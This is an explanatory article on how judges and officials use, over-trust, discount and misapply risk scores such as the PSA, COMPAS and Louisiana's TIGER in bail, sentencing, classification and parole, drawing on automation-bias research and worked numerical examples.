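# Over-trust and misuse of risk scores and other decision models in charging, bail and sentencing

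## Risk scores and the decisions they inform

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or face a new arrest. Criminal justice officials get the score from a risk assessment tool, which may be a questionnaire, a formula or a trained model. Many agencies also attach a recommendation to each score, such as release without cash bail. Judges and other officials can usually depart from the score or recommendation, and a decision that does so is called an override.

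American courts and corrections agencies use such tools widely, and most of the research on them comes from the United States. Some critics fear that officials defer to a score even when the case file shows that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Others worry that officials ignore the scores, in which case even an accurate tool changes little. In their review of the field, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore treat three questions as separate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and how seeing its output affects judges' decisions.

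### From arrest to parole

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. No single jurisdiction uses all the tools applied to him below.

A prosecutor decides whether to charge someone, and with what, or whether to offer diversion, a programme of treatment or service in place of prosecution. In a report for the Brookings Institution, Alex Chohlas-Wood mentions district attorneys in Chicago and New York who used predictive models to concentrate their efforts on people at high risk. San Francisco's district attorney instead used an algorithm to hide information about race in the case materials before a prosecutor chose the charge, and it produced no risk score.

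At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. In many places, pretrial staff have already scored the defendant on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula with nine factors. New York City has its own tool, with a score that starts at 25 and loses points. Judges see the score next to a recommendation, on a sheet explained in a bench card from the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA, 2026). A high score counts in a defendant's favor in New York but against the defendant under the PSA.

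If a defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts him, a judge sets the sentence, often with a background report from a probation officer. That report may include scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial assessment with dozens of scales. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, objected to the use of COMPAS at his sentencing, but the state's supreme court rejected his arguments in 2016.

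If he gets probation, an officer decides how closely to supervise him. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a handbook from the tool's developer, Northpointe, suggests that probation departments first sort their caseloads with the violence and recidivism scales and give the full assessment only to people who score moderate or high. If he goes to prison, staff assign him a security level, and a parole board later decides whether he can leave early. Northpointe, now called equivant, offers a separate version of COMPAS for people who have spent more than 18 months in prison (equivant, 2017). The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Operational Development* describes a parole framework that combines objective risk factors with the board's professional judgement.

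### How a score is built

The philanthropic Laura and John Arnold Foundation funded the PSA and built it from old court records. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers assembled nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases, then kept only the 746,525 in which the defendant had been released at some point before trial, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come back to court. From 960 potential risk factors, the researchers chose nine: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2016).

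Staff look up these facts and add points for three separate outcomes. The point tables are public. With those in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the work of the initiative that now maintains the tool, anyone can score the man with the stolen car:

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
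| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table. For example, seven or eight points for a new arrest become a 5, and the violence flag appears at four points or more. Small facts can change the result. If he were 23 with the same record, he would lose two points and drop to a 4. The pending charge, which no court has yet proved, adds more points to the new-arrest score than any other fact. A 20-year-old who faces a violent charge while another charge is pending gets the violence flag even with no convictions.

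Each jurisdiction turns risk scores into recommendations with its own decision table, which most call a release conditions matrix. In Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), a score of 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest leads to Release Level 2 of three, which means court reminders, a check-in with a case manager at least once a month, and any further conditions the judge orders. Montana judges may depart from the table because of the circumstances of the defendant or the case, such as a serious charge or a violence flag. The City of New Orleans has published a matrix in which the same two scores lead to Risk Level 4 of five, and a violence flag adds another level.

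Both places also depart from the advice of the tool's custodian, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, whose *Responsible Use of the PSA* warns against automatically moving defendants to a stricter level because of the charge or any other fixed criterion. New Orleans does this for the violence flag, and Montana does so for repeat drunk driving and for assault on a partner or family member. A judge who follows "the PSA" in either place is therefore following a local committee's rules as well as a formula.

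COMPAS, which dates from 1998, works differently. Its core version has 41 scales by the handbook's count, and an agency can use as many of them as it likes. Some scales describe a person's needs, such as financial problems, while others predict outcomes such as recidivism. The general recidivism score draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency, according to the *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016). The violence score draws on past violence, past non-compliance, problems with work or schooling, age at intake and age at first arrest.

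The software then ranks the person against a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders, and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60 per cent of the norm group and riskier than 30 per cent. Typically 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The decile is a rank, so it gives no probability of rearrest, and it depends on the norm group used. Northpointe drew its norms from more than 30,000 assessments at prisons, jails, parole and probation sites in 2004 and 2005, and the leaders of each agency choose which group to compare their people with. The same answers can yield a higher decile when the norm group is probationers than when it is prisoners. In the handbook, Northpointe describes the crudest way to read the resulting chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", and calls it simplistic but a good place to start.

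Neither tool uses everything a judge can see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is informative things that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Letting judges override a score can improve predictions by bringing in U, but it can also worsen them by bringing in ε. A judge may also override a score for reasons other than prediction, such as deterrence or punishment, so an override is not in itself evidence that the judge misjudged the risk.

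### How well the scores predict

Most of the tools in use are simple statistical formulas, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, though journalists and lawyers often call them artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working example of machine learning, in which a computer fits many versions of a model to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. That example, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, is a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees.

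One likely reason is that machine learning gains most on rich data such as images or text, while a criminal record amounts to an age and a few counts. Studies that compared simple and complicated models on crime data gave mixed results. Chohlas-Wood describes a simulation in which Jung and colleagues used a checklist with only two items, a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. Judges in the jurisdiction they studied released from about 50 to almost 90 per cent of defendants. Jung and colleagues estimated that if all the judges had followed the checklist, they would have detained 30 per cent fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct.

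The share of correct predictions can be a very misleading measure of how good a formula is. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers mostly report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Ties count as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

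A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. These values are well above chance, but the tools still rank a pair of people wrongly about three times in ten. Fazel and colleagues (2022) found a wider range for nine sentencing tools, from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the extreme values.

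The AUC measures only ranking. A judge who wants to know how often people with a given score are rearrested needs calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, about 10 per cent of them are rearrested. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is a serious gap, because a score can rank people equally well in two places but correspond to quite different rearrest rates. Montana's matrix gives the man with the stolen car, who scores a 5, a 57 per cent chance of staying arrest-free. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts the figure for a 5 at 74 per cent. For the top score of 6, the figures are 46 per cent in Montana and 70 per cent in Boone County. A judge who used Montana's figures in Boone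 County would expect almost twice as many arrests among people with a 6 as actually occur.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can't determine where "high risk" should begin. Suppose Montana's courts jailed everyone with a score of 5 or 6. By the state's figures, 57 of every 100 people jailed with a 5 would not have been arrested again if released. If the courts jailed only people with a 6, those 57 would go free, but so would the 43 who would be arrested again. Lowering the cut-off always prevents more arrests but restricts more people needlessly, and no statistic can determine how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the cut-off as a normative choice. So does Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which tells jurisdictions to base the matrix on their "shared values and priorities". Its *Promoting Success* also tells them to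 leave detention out of the matrix altogether.

### Why officials may not know how a score arose

Trade secrecy is the most familiar cause of opacity, the user's inability to see how a tool produced its output. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools and quotes researchers who complain that the owner of COMPAS refuses to share the tool's factors, weights and scaling. Those who reconstructed COMPAS as a weighted sum had to infer the formula without access to it. A court or legislature could end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

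Disclosure would help much less with a random forest. Even if its owner published all its code, a parole board member would have no practical way to trace one prisoner's facts through hundreds of trees to the result. The obstacle is complexity, and the remedy is a simpler model or a separate method of explanation. Secrecy and complexity don't always go together. COMPAS is secret but, as far as anyone can tell, fairly simple.

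The PSA is public and simple, but a judge may understand it no better than a secret or complex tool. The *PSA Scoring App* adds up the points and prepares a report with the results and the matching release level. Only training helps with this, because a judge who hasn't been shown the point tables can't tell from a score of 5 that two of the seven points behind it came from the defendant's age, and may count his youth against him a second time.

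### A new use in Michigan's prisons

Agencies are still finding new uses for risk scores. On 1 December 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections plans to start a pilot of a redesigned classification system at selected men's prisons. The department describes the system as a response to rising violence in prisons across the country, in an announcement that Mathews (2026) reproduced for a local radio station in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Recidiviz, a non-profit that supports criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped develop the system. Staff would use continuously updated data instead of inputs they now collect on a schedule, and the department wants to test the tool before considering wider use.

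The output affects daily life in prison. Michigan's prisons hold about 32,000 people and have four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* describes Level I as allowing the most movement and activities, and Level V as having close supervision and the least movement. People at lower levels may also have more access to vocational training and higher education.

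The department expects to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the department did not explain in its announcement how it calculated that figure, which makes the claim hard to assess. The figure could refer to a better AUC, which would be a large gain, or to a larger share of violent prisoners identified in advance, which any agency can achieve by lowering its cut-off and holding more people at Level V. FOX 2 Detroit calls the system artificial intelligence. The department does not, although Recidiviz uses the term for its wider platform. Cartwright adds that the department has not said publicly what information will go into the assessments or whether staff can override a classification.

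## Why people defer to a machine's output or discount it

An official who is free to override a score still has to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output even though better evidence was available.

Both errors can happen at a bail hearing. Suppose a court dismissed the pending charge against the man with the stolen car this morning, but his PSA report still counts it. That charge accounts for three of the seven points behind his new-arrest score of 5. A judge who has the dismissal order in the file but still relies on the 5 makes an error of commission. Or suppose the police report mentions a threat to a witness. None of the PSA's nine factors covers threats, so the threat doesn't appear on the score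 sheet, and a judge who therefore skips the police report makes an error of omission. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat contrary evidence of this kind as part of the concept of automation bias. If the file held neither document, the judge might still decide wrongly, but not because of automation bias.

### The flight experiments

The research began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, despite cockpit indicators that contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

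Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a more controlled experiment from her work with Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, in which the plane passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

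Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events and so caught 97 per cent of them, while those with it missed 2.44 and caught 59 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent for the second figure, which doesn't match her own average.) Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

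Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid's help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. Evidence of automation bias is therefore not enough to show that people would do better without the machine. The students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

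Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, telling students they must check every instruction, and showing the word "Verify" next to each one made no significant difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the computer failed to flag. A line on a score sheet reminding judges to use their own judgement seems closer to the "Verify" prompt than to this training, so it may not help much.

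### Not looking, or looking and deferring

A student who follows a wrong instruction from the computer may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and trusted the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices, and each time they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly went with whichever was more reliable, and on average did not favor the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check their gauges.

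Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, and they compare it to negligence. In strong automation bias, a person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The difference affects which remedies work. Putting the dismissal order on top of the file would help a judge who hadn't read it, but would do little for one who had read it and assumed the software must already have accounted for it.

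Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that attention links the two kinds of error. They argue that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to cover. This does no harm while the machine is right, so they learn to check less. When the machine fails, they may not look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. This would explain how someone can open the right document and still miss its point. Parasuraman and Manzey also hold that people over-trust the machine, which is somewhat at odds with Skitka's students' low estimates of their machine's reliability.

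If deferring to a machine's output is a habit, it is hard to unlearn in a courtroom, because a judge who detains someone needlessly may never find out, unlike a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine and learns of the mistake within minutes.

### What makes people more likely to defer

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which draws on earlier experiments, lists complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that may increase over-reliance. Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, though. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias even when people had a single task, such as reading a heart trace. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that some errors under an unreasonable workload aren't automation bias. If a court gives a judge two minutes for each bail hearing, the judge may have no real chance to check the score, and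 the court's schedule is more naturally to blame than automation bias.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to increase when a machine recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis. On this evidence, a release conditions matrix carries more risk of bias than a PSA score alone.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. Researchers have tested it with bail and recidivism predictions. It does not depend on trust in computers, so a colleague's guess could have the same effect as a risk score. A judge could guard against anchoring by writing down an estimate before looking at the score, but this would not change a belief that computers are objective.

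Evidence is mixed on whether people defer to computers because they believe computers are superior. In the flight experiment, students who said the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her co-workers later found only a weak link between commission errors and belief in the superiority of computers. An earlier experiment had found a strong link, but the students in it could see all the relevant information with little effort. Skitka's group suggested that beliefs matter less, and effort more, when the evidence is harder to get. That seems to apply to an official who has a thick case file and a one-page score sheet.

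Low confidence in their own judgement may also lead people to defer to a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies that identify both confidence and experience as causes of automation bias, but experience doesn't always protect against it. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice on mammograms, while experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

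Being accountable to others can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups showed less bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* calls the effect of social accountability important for elected officials such as judges. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

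### When people discount the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became more reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after watching it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake.

People may discount an algorithm's output because they expect too much of it at the start and doubt that it can learn from its mistakes, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). Risk tools often rank people wrongly, so judges have many chances to be disappointed. Judges also see a skewed sample of the mistakes, because a person rated low-risk may come back to court on a new charge, but a person detained on a high score has no chance to prove the tool wrong.

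Lack of control also makes people averse to algorithms, according to a review by Burton and colleagues that the same paper summarises. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Officials may therefore be more willing to use a tool if they can override it.

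Other experiments found the opposite. In the six reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. People may start out fairly trusting and lose that trust once they see errors, which would reconcile this result with Dietvorst's findings. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research showing that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. If so, experiments on students and the general public probably overstate how far an experienced judge would defer.

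People may also follow a machine only when its output matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In Dutch experiments, Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. Skitka had earlier compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, so she couldn't rule out that a human adviser would have had the same effect.

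In a second experiment, Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

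Selective adherence is easy to miss in court statistics. Two judges could each follow 80 per cent of recommendations, but one might override them evenly across racial groups while the other makes nearly all the lenient overrides for white defendants.

### What an adherence rate can't show

Even without bias of that kind, an adherence rate is a poor measure of whether officials rely on a tool too much. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Each override either corrects one of the tool's 30 wrong answers or replaces one of its 70 right answers with a wrong one.

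| What the officer does | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Right decisions | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100% |
| Overrides 5, all errors | 5 | 0 | 75 | 95% |
| Overrides 5, all correct outputs | 0 | 5 | 65 | 95% |
| Overrides 30 at random | 9 | 21 | 58 | 70% |

The last row shows an average result, because 30 per cent of randomly chosen outputs will be wrong on average. Of the four officers, this one looks the most independent but makes the worst decisions.

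The officer who ends with 75 correct decisions followed 25 wrong outputs. Whether that counts as over-reliance depends on how many of the tool's errors the officer could have detected from the files. If the files contained signs of only the five errors the officer corrected, nobody could have done better. If they contained signs of 20 errors, the officer over-relied on the tool 15 times, even though the adherence rate is the same.

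Researchers who study real courts can usually count overrides but can't tell whether they improved decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high override rates but limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Green (2022) is more pessimistic. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he compares 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people can't reliably do the checking that such policies expect of them.

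### When it makes sense to defer

Overriding the tool improves the expected result only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. The tool in the example is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the officer needs evidence strong enough to raise the chance of error above 50 per cent. Such evidence must be more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as common among the tool's errors as among its correct outputs.

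Suppose a tool gets 70 of 100 cases right, and a warning sign appears in 40 per cent of the cases it gets wrong and 20 per cent of those it gets right. The sign is informative, since it is twice as common among the errors. But an officer who overrides the tool every time the sign appears corrects 12 errors and reverses 14 correct outputs, leaving 68 right decisions instead of 70. If the sign appeared in only 10 per cent of the correct cases, the officer would reverse seven correct outputs and end with 75 right decisions.

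Deferring to a fairly accurate tool is rational when an official has only a vague impression to set against it. The dismissal order is different because it shows that one of the tool's inputs is wrong, so the official can correct the score. Skitka's students had even less excuse for deferring, since their gauges were never wrong and took only a glance to read. Few judges have anything that dependable to check a score against, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the flight results to courts.

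### Blame

These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but an elected judge has more reason to fear releasing a defendant who then commits a serious crime, because reporters and election opponents can name the judge who let him out. They can't do the same when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released.

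Suppose a judge cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant is arrested again if released, *R* the blame for a wrongful release and *D* the blame for a needless detention. The expected blame is *pR* for release and (1 − *p*)*D* for detention, so the judge detains the defendant whenever *p* is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if *R* and *D* are equal, and 10 per cent if *R* is nine times *D*. By Montana's figures, 43 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 are arrested again, so the judge would release them under the first threshold and jail them under the second.

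A recommendation can change *R*. A judge who releases someone can put some of the blame on the tool if it advised release, but looks reckless if it advised against it. A judge who wants to avoid blame would therefore follow strict recommendations readily, and follow lenient ones only if the public seemed likely to accept the tool as an excuse. To an observer, this could look like automation bias towards strict recommendations and algorithm aversion towards lenient ones, even if the judge had read every file carefully.

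Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran the best direct test so far of how people blame judges who agree or disagree with an algorithm. In two survey experiments on three representative American samples, they found no support for the blame patterns that ethicists had feared. But their respondents were members of the public, and a judge may act on a fear of blame that the public wouldn't assign. Interviews with judges provide more direct evidence about that fear.

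Fear of blame also means that accountability may not cure automation bias. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argued that people who know what their audience wants will tailor their judgements to it. Skitka's students had to answer for their accuracy, so they had reason to check the gauges. A judge whose voters mainly want dangerous people locked up has much less reason to look for errors in a high score than in a low one.

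## How risk scores are misread and misapplied

A judge who distrusts risk scores can still misread them. She may think "high risk" means that a defendant will probably commit a violent crime, halve that probability because she doubts the tool, and still be well above the true figure. More scepticism wouldn't fix her mistake, because she has misunderstood the label. Misapplication covers both misreadings like hers and using a score for a question, person or population that the tool's designers did not have in mind.

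### Labels that hide the number

In a hypothetical court, 50 of 1,000 defendants would face a new arrest for violence if released. A tool labels 100 of the 1,000 "high risk", including 15 of those 50.

| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Not labelled | 35 | 865 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Defendants labelled "high risk" are three times as likely as the average defendant to be arrested for a violent offence (15 per cent against 5 per cent), so the label is informative. Even so, 85 of every 100 people with the label are not arrested for a violent offence. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" overestimates a 15 per cent chance as more than 50 per cent.

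Labels make this inflation more likely because "high" describes a defendant's risk relative to other defendants, while the judge wants to know how likely he is to hurt someone. When the outcome is rare, a defendant can be "high" risk and still be unlikely to hurt anyone. There is also no agreed probability at which risk counts as "high". *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) notes that private companies often don't disclose how they set their category cutoffs, whereas a public agency in Virginia defined "low risk" through an open process.

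One remedy is to show judges the number, as a percentage or as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 people. Garrett and Monahan summarise the experiments on this, most of which concern other decisions, such as whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. In many, people perceived a risk differently when they read it as a frequency instead of a percentage, although the two are mathematically the same. But in a 2014 study of civil commitment by Evans and Salekin, judges gave the two formats equal weight and regarded categories as stronger evidence than either. If judges treat risk scores the same way, categories influence them most, even though they are the least informative format.

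Judges also tend to prefer categories, though they may still accept more detail. When Pennsylvania's sentencing commission surveyed court professionals, respondents found risk information easiest to understand when they received all of it, and they preferred tables to graphs. But only 200 of the 962 people asked replied, and the format people prefer may not be the one they read most accurately. Research on whether graphs improve decisions in criminal cases is inconclusive.

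Training could help with any format, but judges may get very little. Garrett and Monahan asked Virginia's sentencing commission for the training that judges received on its risk assessment tool. That training was two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges.

### Counting the same fact twice

A score of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70. If a judge doubles the odds because the defendant has a long criminal record, they become 60 to 70, and the probability rises to 60/(60 + 70), or about 46 per cent. The tool has already raised its estimate because of the same convictions, so the extra 16 percentage points reflect no new information. Doubling might be reasonable if the judge had started from the odds for an average defendant. A judge who counts the record twice and detains everyone above 40 per cent would jail this defendant by mistake.

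A fact outside the formula can justify an adjustment, but often a smaller one than it would on its own, because the score may already partly reflect it. For example, homeless defendants may be more likely to have missed court dates, which the PSA already counts.

A judge using COMPAS can also make the reverse mistake of not counting the current charge at all, because they assume the score covers it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, point out that the general and violence scores leave out the current charge. They found a person in Florida with a kidnapping charge and no earlier crimes who had the lowest possible score. Northpointe maintains that the current charge does not help to predict future violence. Even if that is right, a judge needs to know that the score leaves out the charge before deciding what else the charge should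 affect.

It is also unclear how much weight COMPAS gives to a criminal record. Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that people with no record should have the lowest scores for their age, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. They subtracted that effect and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with little success, which suggests that the record has only a weak influence. If so, a judge who treats a defendant with a long record as riskier than the score indicates may be correcting the score rather than counting the record twice. But Rudin and colleagues lacked many of the questionnaire answers, and only the company behind COMPAS can check their reconstruction. A judge with a PSA score can look up the weight given to a criminal record in the point tables.

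### Answering the wrong question

A forecast of rearrest is a poor measure of dangerousness. The man with the stolen car scores 5 out of 6 for a new arrest but has no violence flag, and a judge who looks only at the 5 may assume he is violent. Arrests also depend on the police. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, many crimes go unreported, and the number that police record varies with their resources. People who behave identically can therefore have different chances of arrest in different neighbourhoods. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome to predict because they depend much less on police activity.

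Risk is an even worse guide to how much blame an offender deserves. According to an evaluation that Garrett and Monahan quote, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points on Virginia's tool for drug and property offenders, and with one more point the tool would not recommend an alternative to prison. Being young, single and out of work doesn't make anyone's crime worse, and many people think that youth makes an offender less culpable. A judge who treats the points as a measure of what the offender deserves would punish him for these traits. The evaluation also found that judges and probation officers considered this group the most in need of services.

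Officials can also use a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend. Eric Loomis made this complaint about COMPAS, and Louisiana has since gone much further. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) describes how the state's corrections department and Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to develop a score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Prison staff were supposed to give people with the highest scores the most counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018 the state began using the scores as one factor among several in parole decisions. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners rated low-risk can apply for parole.

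The change of purpose matters because mistakes have different consequences. If TIGER overrates someone's risk when staff are assigning treatment, he attends a class he didn't need. If it overrates him under the new law, he may spend extra years in prison. A cut-off that makes sense for assigning treatment may therefore be far too low under the new law. Most of TIGER's inputs are also facts about the past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and none reflects what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself. That is a minor defect when the score is used to assign treatment, but a serious one when it is used to determine whether anyone will hear about his rehabilitation.

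The state cancelled Calvin Alexander's parole hearing because he was rated a moderate risk. Alexander is 70 and nearly blind, and he uses a wheelchair. He had already taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, persuaded the parole board to release him in 2021, and ProPublica found that he had not violated parole in almost four years. Allen's case shows why a hearing can be worth having, though it doesn't prove his rating wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend.

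The law's sponsor said it would make the parole system more efficient. Louisiana cancelled at least 70 parole hearings because of risk ratings between August and mid-December 2024. Average monthly paroles fell from 32 in 2023 to six. The new rules also required unanimous votes and longer clean disciplinary records, so the scores can't account for the whole drop. The legislature wrote the misapplication into law and removed board members' power to override it, so it didn't depend on them misreading or over-trusting the scores.

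### Weights from another place or time

A score can mislead even when every fact about the defendant is right and the judge asks the right question, because the tool may have been built on records from a state with a different rearrest rate. If 40 per cent of released defendants were rearrested in that state but only 20 per cent are in the state that adopts the tool, the average odds fall from 40 to 60 (0.67) to 20 to 80 (0.25). As long as each risk factor has the same effect in both states, everyone's true odds are three eighths of what the tool reports, so a reported 50 per cent chance is really about 27 per cent. The AUC would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the tool ranks defendants, and the ranking stays the same.

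A tool can go out of date in the same way even if it is only used in one state. Garrett and Monahan note that reminders reduce missed court dates. A court that starts sending them should therefore expect fewer missed dates than a formula based on older records predicts.

A tool's weights can also suit one group better than another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Skeem and colleagues showing that a tool may overestimate women's risk of recidivism if it treats them like men. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that the evidence is too weak to show how tools would perform outside the settings where researchers have studied them. An agency that borrows a tool from elsewhere therefore needs to check it against its own records.

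### Errors on the form

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. He noticed only afterwards that one of the inputs was wrong. When he went back to the board the next year with the same faulty score, he couldn't show that the error had changed the result, because the company that makes COMPAS kept its weights secret. Rudin and colleagues conclude that letting people check their inputs is not enough unless they can also see how the tool combines them.

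Data-entry errors can affect simple tools too. Rudin and colleagues also describe a Californian defendant with a long criminal history whom a court released after someone entered far too low a figure for part of his record. By their account, he murdered a bystander before his trial.

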